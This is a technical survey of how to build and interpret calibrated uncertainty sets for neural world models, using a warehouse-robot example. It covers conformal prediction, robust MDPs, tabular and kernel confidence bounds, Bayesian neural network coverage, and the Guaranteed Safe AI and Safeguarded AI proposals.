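# Calibrated uncertainty sets for neural network world models

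## What an uncertainty set for a learned world model promises

A world model, or dynamics model, is a learned model that predicts the next state or observation of an environment from the current one and an action. Robots, driving systems and game-playing agents use world models to try out actions in simulation before taking them. Most world models today are neural networks, and a network's single best prediction doesn't show how far off it may be. An uncertainty set is a set of possible outcomes, or of possible laws of motion, that should contain the true one with a known probability. Anyone who wants to prove that an AI system will behave safely needs such sets, because a proof about a model applies to the world only to the extent that the model matches the world.

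*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) defines a world model broadly, as a compressed model of how the physical world changes state, under finite computing resources. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a narrower, functional definition, in which the model turns the history of observations and actions into an internal state, then outputs a probability distribution over what follows a given action. The functional definition is the useful one here because coverage is a property of predictions.

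### From one step to twenty

The state of a small wheeled robot crossing a warehouse floor can be described by four numbers, its position and velocity along each of the floor's two axes. A network takes the state and a motor command and predicts the state a tenth of a second later. To predict two seconds ahead, the robot's planner runs the network 20 times, feeding each predicted state back in with the next motor command. This multi-step prediction is called a rollout, and the number of steps is its horizon, H.

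Errors compound in this loop, because from the second step onward the network works from its own slightly wrong output. *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) sets out the standard bound. Suppose the one-step error never exceeds ε anywhere the rollout goes, and the network never stretches the distance between two states by more than a factor L, its Lipschitz constant. The error after each step is then at most L times the error before it, plus a fresh ε. Starting from zero error, H steps give at most

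ε × (1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1)).

If ε is 1 cm for the robot, with speed errors rescaled to centimetres, the bound after 20 steps is about 9 cm for L = 0.9, 20 cm for L = 1, 57 cm for L = 1.1 and 187 cm for L = 1.2. These are worst cases, and real errors may partly cancel. The bound's premise is a bigger problem, because a low average error on held-out data does not guarantee that the error stays below ε everywhere the rollout goes.

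How quickly prediction error grows over a rollout varies a good deal between models. *SmallWorlds* (2025) tested several world models on increasingly long rollouts. MoSim's error started low and then grew exponentially, which the paper links to the model's use of only the preceding state. Three other models degraded less as the horizon grew. On a task with a spinning object, the error even fell, probably because the object came to rest and became easy to predict.

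These errors come from two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the system. For example, the wheels slip a little differently on each run, even with the same command from the same spot. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, as when the robot reaches a wet patch unlike any in its training data. More data reduces epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty.

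### Two objects under one name

Researchers use "uncertainty set" in two senses, and a verifier (a procedure that checks a system against a safety requirement) can do different things with each kind of set.

A prediction region is a set of future states, observations or whole trajectories. To build one for the robot, engineers run it many times under its current policy, the rule it uses to pick actions, and record how far it strays from the predicted path. They then draw a tube around each new prediction, wide enough to contain most of these deviations. In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) use a tube of this kind around a pedestrian's predicted path, and the planner must choose a plan that is safe for every trajectory inside it. For collision avoidance, this means adding the tube's radius to the safety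 margin at every step. If the robot's own tube has a radius of 30 cm and its predicted path stays 40 cm clear of the shelves, the robot will miss the shelves with at least the tube's stated probability of containing its path.

That probability holds only for the policy that generated the recorded runs. If the robot starts taking corners faster, its deviations may grow, and the guarantee no longer applies to the old radius.

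A confidence set, by contrast, is a set of transition functions, which map a state and an action to the next state or to a distribution over next states. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) surveys the well-developed theory that verification research has for such sets. An ordinary Markov decision process has states, actions and exactly known transition probabilities. A robust one replaces the known probabilities with a set, and an imaginary adversary called "nature" picks the member that is worst for the agent. The verifier computes the policy's performance against that choice. If the set contains the true transition function, the policy's true performance is at least that good. This holds for every policy at once, including one that a planner designs after seeing the set.

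The worst-case check can be too conservative. A slippery floor would affect the robot in much the same way at every position, so the unknown probabilities should vary together. Yet many methods assume rectangularity, which lets the probabilities vary independently across states and actions. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026), for example, considers only sets of this type. The worst case can then be a floor that is slippery exactly where slipping does the most harm, and the check may reject policies that are safe. Methods still assume rectangularity because the dependencies within the set determine how hard the computation is, as Suilen and colleagues explain. Their setting also has finitely many states. For a network with continuous inputs, the verifier has to propagate a whole set of possible states through 20 steps, and that set can grow in the same way as the error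 bound above.

A prediction region has to be wide enough for both kinds of uncertainty, while a confidence set needs width only for the epistemic kind, because each of its members can be a probability distribution that already accounts for wheel slip. A verifier can derive a prediction region from a confidence set by fixing a policy and working out where the robot might go. It can't derive a confidence set from a prediction region, because a region that holds for 95% of one policy's runs doesn't constrain the dynamics in states that policy seldom visits.

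### What "95%" can mean

Coverage is the probability that an uncertainty set contains the truth. A figure such as 95% is hard to interpret without knowing what the probability averages over.

Marginal coverage averages over the random draw of both the calibration data and the test case. Suppose nine runs in ten take place on dry concrete and one in ten on wet tile. A region that contains the robot's path on every dry run and on half of the wet ones has marginal coverage of 95%. Conditional coverage is coverage at a given state or input, and on wet tile it is only 50%. A verifier can't determine coverage on wet tile from the marginal coverage alone.

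A third notion, the calibration-conditional guarantee, sits between them and has a confusingly similar name. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues use this guarantee, in which the condition is the calibration data set. Under marginal coverage, an unlucky set of calibration runs can still produce a tube that is too thin. A calibration-conditional guarantee limits that risk. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of calibration data, the tube covers at least 1 − α of future runs, still averaged over dry and wet floors. To achieve this, they calibrate at a stricter level, lowering the permitted failure rate α by √(ln(1/δ)/2N) for N calibration runs. With α at 10% and δ at 1%, the correction exceeds α unless N is at least 231.

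Joint coverage is the probability that every step of a trajectory lies in its region. Safety arguments nearly always need it, because a collision at any step is a failure. Joint coverage can be much lower than the coverage at each step. If 20 regions each cover 95% and misses at different steps are independent, all 20 hold in only 36% of runs. Without any assumption about dependence, the guaranteed joint coverage is zero. One way to get joint coverage is to score each calibration run by its largest deviation over the horizon and set a single radius from those scores, as Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues do.

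Long-run coverage is the share of steps covered over a long sequence. It does not guarantee coverage at any particular step. Methods that target it adjust their sets as they run. The planner in *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (2025) enlarges its regions after a miss and shrinks them after a hit. A robot with 95% long-run coverage over 10,000 steps may miss 500 times, and the definition allows all 500 misses to occur on one stretch of wet tile.

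Calibration differs from coverage in that it is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If the network is well calibrated, the robot clears a gap about 70% of the time when the network gives it a 70% chance, and likewise for other stated probabilities. Coverage concerns one set at one level, and most theorems guarantee only a minimum. A 95% region as large as the warehouse always contains the robot, so it satisfies its coverage guarantee but is badly calibrated and useless. Even perfect calibration at every single step doesn't determine joint coverage, because joint coverage also depends on how errors at different steps depend on each other.

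Guarantees can also be finite-sample or asymptotic. A finite-sample guarantee holds for the amount of data available, such as 300 calibration runs on a robot. An asymptotic guarantee describes the limit as data or computation grows without bound, and may not establish how far a robot with 300 runs is from that limit.

### Three ways to build the sets

A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained separately on the same task, usually from different random starting weights. Engineers treat disagreement among the members as uncertainty and often summarise it by the spread, the standard deviation across members. On dry concrete, where data are plentiful, the members should agree. On wet tile they may extrapolate differently, which would alert the planner, but this is not guaranteed. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) says an ensemble's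 quality depends on the diversity of its members. It calls ensembles of around five members inadequate for long rollouts and uses 100.

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed value for each. Training uses the data to update a prior distribution into a posterior. Each draw of weights from the posterior gives a complete transition function, so 50 draws give 50 versions of the robot's dynamics and 50 rollouts to compare. Computing the exact posterior is infeasible for networks of useful size, so practitioners approximate it.

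Both methods therefore produce collections of transition functions. Such a collection could serve as a confidence set, but only if we know how often it contains the true function. Theorems establish this for small tabular models and for kernel models, under their own assumptions.

Conformal prediction instead leaves the trained model unchanged and measures its errors on held-out calibration data, using a nonconformity score, a number that expresses how badly an outcome fits the prediction. It then sizes the region so that it would have contained the required share of the calibration outcomes, with a small correction. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024) stress in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* that the method makes no assumptions about the learned model or the form of the data distribution, and that its marginal coverage guarantee holds in finite samples. The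 region is still valid when the network is poor, but it is wider. Because the output is a prediction region, it is tied to one policy.

### When the calibration data stop being representative

The guarantee rests on one assumption about the data, exchangeability, which means that reordering the data does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one fixed distribution are exchangeable. Cards dealt from a shuffled deck are too, although they are not independent. Successive states of one moving robot are not exchangeable, because reversing their order would have the robot drive backwards. Researchers therefore choose carefully what to count as one data point. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues use a whole trajectory. *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026) uses single transitions, and has to assume that those met in use are exchangeable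 with those in the calibration set.

Distribution shift, a difference between the data used for training or calibration and the data seen in use, breaks the assumption. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the dynamics stay the same, for example when the robot moves to a building with more wet tile. Under a shift in the dynamics, the same input leads to a different outcome, for example because a tyre has worn down. *When Environments Shift* (2026) lists causes of shift for vehicles in traffic, including traffic density, road visibility and social norms, and concludes that planners cannot simply reuse the old calibration data.

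An agent causes policy-induced shift by changing its own behaviour. In the example of Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, a pedestrian who would cross in front of a slow car may wait when the car accelerates. The car's plan depends on the size of the tube around the pedestrian, but the right size depends on how the pedestrian responds to that plan. Each policy update can therefore change the right tube size, which in turn changes the plan.

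A planner creates shift by optimising, even in an empty warehouse where nothing changes. Wang and colleagues point out that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. Suppose the planner compares 100 candidate paths that all truly pass the shelves at the same distance, and the model's errors about that distance are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 cm. A region of plus or minus 19.6 cm covers 95% of the candidates. The planner picks the path with the largest predicted clearance, which here is the one whose clearance the model overestimates most. On average that error is about 25 cm, and the region misses the chosen path roughly 92% of the time. Real candidates differ in their true merits and their errors are correlated, so the effect is usually milder, but it grows with the number of candidates. A confidence set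 that contains the true transition function avoids this problem because its guarantee covers all 100 paths at once.

### Verifying an AI system against a world model

These distinctions matter most to safety proposals that depend on the world model being right, or wrong by a known amount. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) describe systems with three parts: a world model, a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a quantitative guarantee that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model. They want the model to handle both Bayesian uncertainty, which comes with probabilities, and Knightian uncertainty, for which no probabilities are available. An unweighted set of transition functions is one way to express Knightian uncertainty.

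They anticipate the objection that the world is too complex to model accurately, and answer that the model should include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee weakens as the model becomes less reliable. According to a footnote, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a policy that provably meets the specification over n steps will meet it in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For the robot's 20 steps, this lower bound is 82% when ε is 1% and 98% when ε is 0.1%. Over 10,000 steps, which is less than 17 minutes of driving, the bound is nearly zero even when ε is 0.1%.

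The answer is sound as far as it goes, but it depends entirely on ε. The bound needs an ε that applies to the policy under verification at each step, given that the model has been right so far, and marginal coverage on old driving data is a weaker guarantee than that. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves note that many machine learning methods tend to be confidently incorrect in novel situations, and they advise designers to assume that distribution shift will occur. They rank world models from Level 0 to Level 5 by how much safety each would provide, and they place a trained black-box simulator at Level 1.

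Critics doubt that the sets can be both valid and tight enough to use. A commenter under the LessWrong post *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* called the claim that they are feasible "risible", and considered the approach suited to well-understood closed domains. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) presents a more optimistic view. It proposes that agents learn a predictive model together with a symbolic abstraction that a verifier can analyse, and cites earlier work in which researchers could measure the error of such abstractions. But the paper is a research vision, and only theorems and experiments can supply the numbers needed to settle the dispute.

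The largest attempt to put the idea into practice, Safeguarded AI, has changed course. Dalrymple launched the £59 million programme, which the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) backs. In an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he said that frontier models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have many of the capabilities the programme had meant to develop. In the revised thesis of May 2026, in *Safeguarded AI*, Nora Ammann, by then programme director, moves £18 million from machine learning to tools for mathematical modelling and proof, and makes cybersecurity the first application. She also judges that timely international agreement on verified "gatekeepers" for powerful AI has become less likely.

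ARIA dropped a planned second call for applications to physical systems and is funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million, according to its *Safeguarded AI* programme page. This moves the programme's main demonstrations away from the hardest part of the original plan, which was learning a model of a physical system, such as a warehouse floor, from data. Program code doesn't need a learned model because a verifier can reason exactly about its definition. In Ammann's thesis, physical systems and models with imprecise probabilities remain later aims, but the programme is due to end in late 2027.

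## Theorems for tabular and kernel models

Confidence sets are best understood for tabular and kernel dynamics models, which are much simpler than neural networks. A tabular model lists the probability of every next state for every state and action. A kernel model predicts the outcome at a new input from the outcomes observed at similar inputs. For both, theorems give a set that contains the true dynamics with a stated probability after a finite number of observations. These theorems are the standard for judging neural methods.

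### Counting transitions in a table

For a system with S states and A actions, a tabular model estimates the transition probabilities for each state-action pair from the observed frequencies of the next states. The usual measure of error is the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between the true and estimated probabilities over all next states. It ranges from 0 to 2, and half of it is the largest error in the probability of any event. At an L1 distance of 0.1, the estimated probability of landing in any group of states, such as those that count as a collision, is off by at most five percentage points.

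Weissman and colleagues proved in 2003 that after n independent observations

P(L1 distance ≥ ε) ≤ (2^S − 2) × exp(−nε²/2).

The exponential bounds the chance that the observed frequency of one particular event exceeds its true probability by ε/2 or more. The factor in front is the number of events, one for each set of states except the empty set and the full set.

Chow, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh (2018), in *Robust Policy Optimization with Baseline Guarantees*, extend this to the whole table. They split the permitted failure probability δ equally among the S × A pairs, so that the chance of a failure anywhere is at most δ. Solving for ε gives each pair a radius of

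√( (2/n) × ln( S × A × (2^S − 2) / δ ) ).

The confidence set consists of every table in which each pair's probabilities lie within that radius of the estimates.

With 10 states, 4 actions, 1,000 visits to each state-action pair and 95% confidence, the logarithm is 13.6 and the radius is 0.165. The confidence level contributes 3.0 to the logarithm, covering all 40 pairs at once adds 3.7, and covering all 1,022 events adds 6.9. With 1,000 states, the contribution from events rises to 693 and the radius to 1.19. The table below also shows how much data would bring the radius back to 0.165.

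| States | Radius at 1,000 visits per pair | Visits per pair for a radius of 0.165 | Total transitions for a radius of 0.165 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.165 | 1,000 | 40,000 |
| 1,000 | 1.19 | about 52,000 | about 207 million |
| 10,000 | 3.73 (no information) | about 510,000 | about 20 billion |

The bottom row is for the warehouse robot, with each of its four numbers divided into only ten bins and four motor commands allowed. Collecting 20 billion transitions at ten per second takes 65 years. Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, say the data needed grows with about the square of the number of states, because the number of state-action pairs and the visits needed per pair both grow roughly in proportion to the number of states.

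Only part of this comes from a loose proof. Suppose the next state is equally likely to be any of 1,000. After 1,000 visits, about 37% of the states will not have appeared, and the observed frequencies will be off by about 0.74 in L1 distance, against the bound of 1.19. A better estimator doesn't remove the problem in general. *Minimax Estimation of Discrete Distributions Under ℓ1 Loss* (Han, Jiao and Weissman, 2015) covers distributions with limited entropy (a measure of how spread out a distribution is) but no fixed limit on the number of states. When the number of observations n is large, the worst-case error is 2h/ln n for the observed frequencies and h/ln n for the best estimator, where h is the entropy limit. At either rate, halving the error requires squaring n.

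Knowledge of physics helps far more. A robot can't cross the warehouse in a tenth of a second, so most next states are impossible. If engineers know in advance that each pair has only ten possible next states, the radius for the 1,000-state system falls from 1.19 to 0.19.

Learning algorithms use the same kind of set while they explore. UCRL2 (Jaksch et al., 2010) works in episodes. At the start of each episode, it builds the set of all decision processes that fit the data so far and follows a policy that would do best in the most favourable one. The episode ends once the number of visits to some state-action pair has doubled. Like a verifier, UCRL2 needs the set to contain the true process, although it plans for the best member of the set rather than the worst. *Improved Analysis of UCRL2 with Empirical Bernstein Inequality* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2019) analyses a variant that gives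 each transition probability its own interval, which is narrower for probabilities close to 0 or 1. The probability that the true process falls outside the set in at least one episode is at most δ/3. The paper's bound on the reward lost while learning depends partly on the number of reachable next states, where the original bound used the total number of states.

### Errors over a rollout

Under a fixed policy, one step of the model maps a probability distribution over states to another. Applying the same step to two distributions can't increase the L1 distance between them. Earlier errors therefore don't grow, and each step adds at most one new radius, as in the L = 1 case of the compounding bound for the robot. For the ten-state system, the L1 distance between the predicted and true distributions is at most 1.98 after 12 steps. After 13 steps the bound is 2.15, which is uninformative because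 the distance can never exceed 2. With 1,000 states, the bound exceeds 2 at step 2.

A sharper argument gives a slightly tighter bound. Suppose the true and estimated systems run side by side, with their random draws matched so that they agree as often as possible. From the same state, they move to the same next state with probability at least 1 − 0.165/2, or 0.9175. They stay together for H steps with probability at least 0.9175^H, so the probability of any event differs between them by at most 1 − 0.9175^H. That is 67% at step 13 and 82% at step 20. If the model gives a 1% risk of collision over 20 steps, the verifier can conclude only that the true risk is below about 83%. Reducing the 20-step gap to five percentage points by adding the per-step errors requires a radius of 0.005. This takes about 1.1 million visits to each pair, or 44 million transitions for a system with ten states.

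A verifier can often get a tighter bound by computing the worst case over the set directly, since the worst table for a particular policy may be less harmful than the general formula allows. In a small numerical example by Chow and colleagues, a policy computed from few samples as if the estimated model were correct did significantly worse than the existing policy. Subtracting a penalty for model error from the reward was safe but overly cautious. Computing the worst case was also safe, and much less cautious.

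### Kernel models and the RKHS norm

A real robot almost never returns to exactly the same position and velocity, so a model of continuous motion has to share information between nearby states. A kernel k(z, z′) measures the similarity of two inputs, each combining a state and an action. The common squared-exponential kernel equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart.

Gaussian process regression uses the kernel to estimate an unknown function f, such as the part of the robot's motion that textbook physics leaves out. It treats f as random, with the kernel as the covariance between its values at any two inputs. From n measurements y, it gives a mean and a variance at every input:

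μ(z) = k(z)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ y

σ²(z) = k(z, z) − k(z)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ k(z).

Here K is the n × n matrix of similarities among the measured inputs, k(z) lists the similarities between z and each of them, and λ is a constant that allows for noise. With λ = 1, taking 99 measurements at a single input lowers σ there from 1 to 0.1. At an input whose similarity to the measured one is 0.5, σ is still 0.87, and at inputs far from the measured one it remains 1.

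If the kernel and λ are fixed, σ depends only on where the measurements were taken, so it stays the same even when the model fits the measured values y badly. Turning σ into a guarantee requires a separate limit on how complicated f can be.

The reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) norm provides that limit. The RKHS contains weighted sums of the kernel centred at different inputs, together with the limits of such sums. The norm is small for functions that vary as gently as the kernel does and large for functions that change abruptly. If two inputs have similarity 0.99, a function that equals 1 at both can have a norm of about 1.0, but one that equals 1 at the first and −1 at the second has a norm of at least 14. The robot's response may change almost that sharply where dry concrete meets wet tile. A function with a true jump has no finite norm under a continuous kernel, because every function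 in the space is continuous.

Chowdhury and Gopalan proved in 2017 that, with probability at least 1 − δ, for every input z at once,

|f(z) − μ(z)| ≤ β σ(z), with β = B + R √( 2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)) ).

B is an upper limit on the RKHS norm of f. R is the scale of the measurement noise, which must have mean zero given all earlier measurements and tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation R. The maximum information gain, γ, is the most information about f that any n measurements could provide. λ is slightly above 1 in this theorem, regardless of the actual noise.

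Suppose f is a correction in centimetres, with B = 2, R = 0.1, γ = 10 and δ = 5%. Then β is about 2.5. With the 99 measurements above, f is within about 0.25 cm of the mean at the measured input, and within 2.2 cm where the similarity is 0.5. Most of β comes from B, so doubling B to 4 makes every interval about 80% wider.

The theorem treats f as fixed, but its formulas come from treating f as random, and the two assumptions conflict. The review *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (Scampicchio, Arcari et al., 2025) notes that a function drawn from a Gaussian process generally lies outside the RKHS of the same kernel with probability one, so treating f as such a draw generally rules out a finite B. The theorem's guarantee therefore doesn't carry over to ordinary Bayesian intervals such as μ ± 2σ, which assume that f is random.

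### When the noise is bounded

The noise condition is a weak point for robots. Wind that pushes a drone in one direction for a minute gives errors that are neither independent nor zero on average. Lahr, Scampicchio and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise*, assume only that the noise stays within known limits. It may be biased, correlated or even adversarial. In the simplest case, with one output and a noise limit w on each of n measurements, the factor in front of σ becomes

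β² = B² + n w²/λ − yᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ y.

The middle term allows for the noise, and the last term subtracts the complexity that f needs to fit the data. When the assumptions hold, the interval always contains f, so there is no δ. This is true for every positive λ, so engineers can search for the λ that gives the narrowest interval. In the general form, each noise constraint has its own λ, and Lahr and colleagues prove that optimising over all these λs gives the tightest interval that the data and assumptions allow.

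The bound was tested on a simulated two-dimensional quadrotor in wind that was stronger horizontally than vertically. Each method was scored on a scale where 0 is the tightest valid bound and 1 is roughly the bound with no data. A quick formula from earlier work averaged 0.70 with 100 measurements and took about 0.01 seconds. Solving the full optimisation problem gives 0 by definition, but it took 0.66 seconds with 100 measurements and about five minutes with 1,000. Gradient descent on the new formula reached nearly 0 with 100 measurements. With 1,000, it averaged 0.15 and took five seconds, which is still too slow for a controller that needs an answer many times a second.

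Dataset size is a more general limit on kernel models. According to Scampicchio and colleagues, the time needed to train an exact Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so ten times as much data takes a thousand times as long. Their review covers many faster approximations, but the bounds above apply to the exact mean and variance.

### Carrying kernel bounds over many steps

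After one step, the kernel bound gives a range of possible states instead of a single state. The obvious way to continue is to compute every possible next state from that range, enclose the result in a simple shape such as an ellipsoid, and repeat. The resulting sets are valid but larger than necessary, because this method lets f take its worst value independently at every step, even though the robot's f stays the same throughout. Rectangular sets of transition probabilities have much the same flaw.

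Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, avoid most of this waste by sampling N whole functions from the Gaussian process posterior. They run a separate rollout with each function, so every rollout follows a single law of motion. If at least one sampled function is within ε of the true one at every input, the true trajectory stays close to that function's rollout.

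To find how many functions this takes, they multiply two probabilities. A random function from the process stays within ε of the mean everywhere with probability at least e^(−φ), where φ depends on the kernel and grows as ε shrinks. The true function is not the mean, and aiming at it instead lowers the probability by at most a further factor of e^(−C), where C depends on B and on the data. For at least one success with probability 1 − δ, the required number is close to

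N = ln(2/δ) × e^(C + φ).

With δ = 1%, a value of 5 for C + φ requires about 800 functions, while a value of 15 requires about 17 million.

A ball around each rollout then covers the remaining error. Its radius still grows with the compounding factor 1 + L + L² + …, but this factor now multiplies only ε and the noise limit instead of the full uncertainty about f. With probability at least 1 − δ, the union of the balls contains the true state at every step (joint coverage). This guarantee assumes that B, a Lipschitz constant and a limit on the noise are known.

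In a simulated lane change, Prajapat and colleagues trained the process on 45 noise-free measurements and predicted 51 steps of 60 milliseconds, or about three seconds. They used up to 20 million sampled functions, and the sets became tight enough to keep the car within the track limits. An earlier method that propagates ellipsoids produced extremely large sets within 14 steps, or 0.84 seconds, after which they were too large to compute with. In a second simulation, which balanced a pendulum, 70 functions were enough. Even so, each update of the plan took about 105 milliseconds on a powerful graphics card, seven times the pendulum's 15-millisecond time step.

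Both examples are small, with an unknown part that depends on only two inputs and tiny noise limits. The required number of functions rises steeply as ε shrinks, and more steeply with more inputs. For the Matérn kernels, which allow rougher functions than the squared-exponential kernel, this number grows exponentially in (1/ε)^(d/ν), where d is the number of inputs and ν measures smoothness. Both examples also use an estimate of φ from random draws, so they are slightly less rigorous than the theorem.

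### Sets that hold at every state and action

With probability at least 1 − δ, tabular and kernel sets contain the true dynamics at every state and action simultaneously, and therefore for every policy. This is the most important property for an agent that plans, because the guarantee holds even when a new policy changes which states the agent visits or when the planner searches for the policy that looks best.

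The data can also come from any policy. Petrik and Russell assume that each recorded next state follows the true transition probabilities, but they assume nothing about how the agent chose its actions. UCRL2 relies on this because it changes its policy between episodes. The guarantee for the kernel sampling method depends on whether one of the sampled functions is close to the truth, which the planner's choice of motor commands doesn't affect.

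A new policy can still make the set useless. If the robot drives into an aisle where it has no data, σ returns to its starting value and the intervals become wide. Chow and colleagues bound the error in a policy's total reward by adding up the model errors at the state-action pairs the policy visits, so the bound loosens when the policy leaves the region that the data covers well. A verifier would want this behavior, since the planner can see where the model is unreliable and stay away.

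Petrik and Russell argue that a planner doesn't need a set that covers all policies, because it will use only one in the end. They build a set that is valid for that policy's worst-case calculation but may exclude the true probabilities. Their method alternates between solving for the best policy and adjusting the set until the two are consistent. The set can be much smaller than one that covers all policies, because most of the radius comes from covering every possible event. But the method samples from a Bayesian posterior, so its guarantee depends on the prior, and the guarantee doesn't apply to a policy that someone chooses later for a different purpose.

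The guarantee doesn't cover changes in the dynamics, such as those caused by a worn tyre. It can also fail if the state leaves out something relevant, such as the weight of the load.

### Whether anyone can know B

Unlike tabular bounds, kernel bounds require a limit B on the norm of an unknown function. Scampicchio and colleagues acknowledge that quantities such as this norm are usually unknown and that engineers typically choose β by rule of thumb. When they do, the theorem no longer guarantees the 95% confidence level.

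Data can show that B is too small, but not that it is large enough. Suppose two measurements at inputs with similarity 0.99 come out as 1 and −1, and the noise is at most 0.2. Then f must have a norm of at least 11.3. With B = 2 and λ = 0.05, the bounded-noise formula gives a β² of about −28, which is impossible, so at least one assumption must be false. However, any function that fits the measurements will fit equally well after we add a narrow bump that is zero at every measured input, and the bump can make the norm arbitrarily large. For the robot, the bump could be a strip of wet tile between two spots where it has driven.

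Engineers can choose a large B to protect against a moderate underestimate, but this does not protect against a function with a jump. With the numbers above, raising B from 2 to 20 makes the intervals about eight times wider. Recovering the old width at a given input takes roughly 66 times as many measurements there, which may be practical if the simulator runs quickly.

Limits on motor power and tyre grip don't justify a value of B. They restrict how quickly the robot's motion can change, but a limit on a function's slope doesn't imply a limit on its RKHS norm. For example, a function with a gentle kink satisfies the slope limit but has no finite norm under the squared-exponential kernel. B also has meaning only for a particular kernel, and engineers usually fit the kernel's width to data by an optimisation that can get stuck in poor solutions, as Scampicchio and colleagues warn. Only experiments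 with a wrong B or kernel can measure how much a wrong choice reduces coverage in practice.

The most convincing reply is that some such assumption is unavoidable. In a continuous space, finitely many measurements place no limit on f between the measured inputs unless f is regular in some way. This also applies to neural networks, and some of the theorems about them assume that a suitable β exists. The kernel theorem at least reduces the assumption to a number that engineers must state before deployment and that later data may prove wrong.

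The guarantee holds only if B is large enough, and δ does not include the chance that B is too small. If engineers think that chance is 10%, a nominal 95% guarantee gives them only about 85%.

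## Theorems for Bayesian neural networks and deep ensembles

A Bayesian neural network uses a prior over its weights instead of a norm limit B. A 95% credible set contains 95% of the posterior probability, and engineers can compute one, at least approximately, for almost any network. But a verifier needs to know how often such sets contain the true dynamics. Statisticians call this frequentist coverage, and it can differ from 95%.

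### How a credible set can miss

If the true function were a random draw from the prior, and the noise model were right, 95% credible sets would contain the truth in 95% of draws. *CLT in high-dimensional Bayesian linear regression with low SNR* (2025) proves an asymptotic version of this for linear regression. But this coverage is an average over draws from the prior. It can be lower for a particular warehouse floor, and the prior may give floors like it almost no probability.

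Let f be the correction, in centimetres, to the robot's predicted motion at two nearby spots, one on dry concrete and one on wet tile. A smooth prior might give f a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 at each spot, with a correlation of 0.99 between them. Suppose the true values are 1 on the concrete and −1 on the tile. After enough measurements on the concrete to determine f there, the posterior for the tile has a mean of 0.99 and a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.99²), or 0.14. Its 95% credible interval, 0.71 to 1.27, excludes the true value in every repetition of the experiment.

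Measurements on the tile correct this only slowly. If each has noise with a standard deviation of 1 cm, 100 measurements typically move the interval to −0.33 ± 0.16. The interval contains −1 in half of all repetitions only after about 2,550 measurements.

When only two numbers are unknown, the data eventually outweigh the prior. This follows from the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, which *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) summarises: for a well-specified model under regularity conditions, the influence of the prior vanishes as data accumulate, and credible sets coincide with frequentist confidence sets. A function on a continuous floor has infinitely many unknown values, and if the prior is too smooth, the credible set may shrink faster than the bias. Bieringer, Kasieczka and colleagues (2023), in *The surrogate Gibbs-posterior of a corrected stochastic MALA*, note that coverage can then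 fall to zero as the data grow.

The theorem guarantees little for neural networks in practice, even though they have finitely many weights. Modern networks often have far more weights than data points, and *Position: There Is No Free Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) calls the theorem's applicability "limited, if not void" for that reason. The weights also have no unique true value, since swapping two hidden units leaves the network's function unchanged. If the model is misspecified, for example because the state omits the mass of the load, the posterior generally has the wrong width even with unlimited data, as *Variational bagging* (2025) explains.

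Another difficulty is that robots choose their actions using what they have already learned, so the data they collect depend on earlier data. *Bernstein-von Mises for Adaptively Collected Data* (2025) shows that with such adaptive data, credible sets can converge to the standard frequentist sets and still have the wrong coverage. The kernel theorem allows for adaptive data.

### What has been proved for networks

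Franssen and Szabó (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification for nonparametric regression using Empirical Bayesian neural networks*, prove a coverage theorem for networks in which only the last layer is Bayesian. They split the data in two, train an ordinary network on the first part, and discard its output layer. This leaves the k units of the last hidden layer, each of which computes a function of the input. The new model is a weighted sum of these k functions. They put a prior on the weights and use the second part of the data to compute the posterior. The credible set is a ball of functions around a centre such as the posterior mean, with a radius r just large enough to contain 95% of the posterior probability.

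The theorem applies to a larger ball, whose radius is r multiplied by a constant and by log³(n), where n is the number of data points. For any coverage level below 100%, the constant can be chosen so that the larger ball contains the true function with at least that probability as n tends to infinity. This holds uniformly over all bounded functions of a given smoothness β, roughly the number of derivatives the function has.

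The assumptions are demanding. Inputs must be independent and uniform over a cube, and the noise must be normal. The user must also know the noise variance and β. Most of the network's weights must be zero, its depth must grow with log n, and k must equal n^(d/(d+2β)) for d inputs. Training must come close to the best fit such a network can achieve. The k functions must be nearly orthogonal, meaning they overlap little.

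Franssen and Szabó show why the last condition matters. If a layer with a single unit is added just before the output, the network can still compute the same function, but k falls to 1. The posterior then covers only one weight, and its credible sets are far too narrow. Two networks that make identical predictions can therefore produce very different credible sets.

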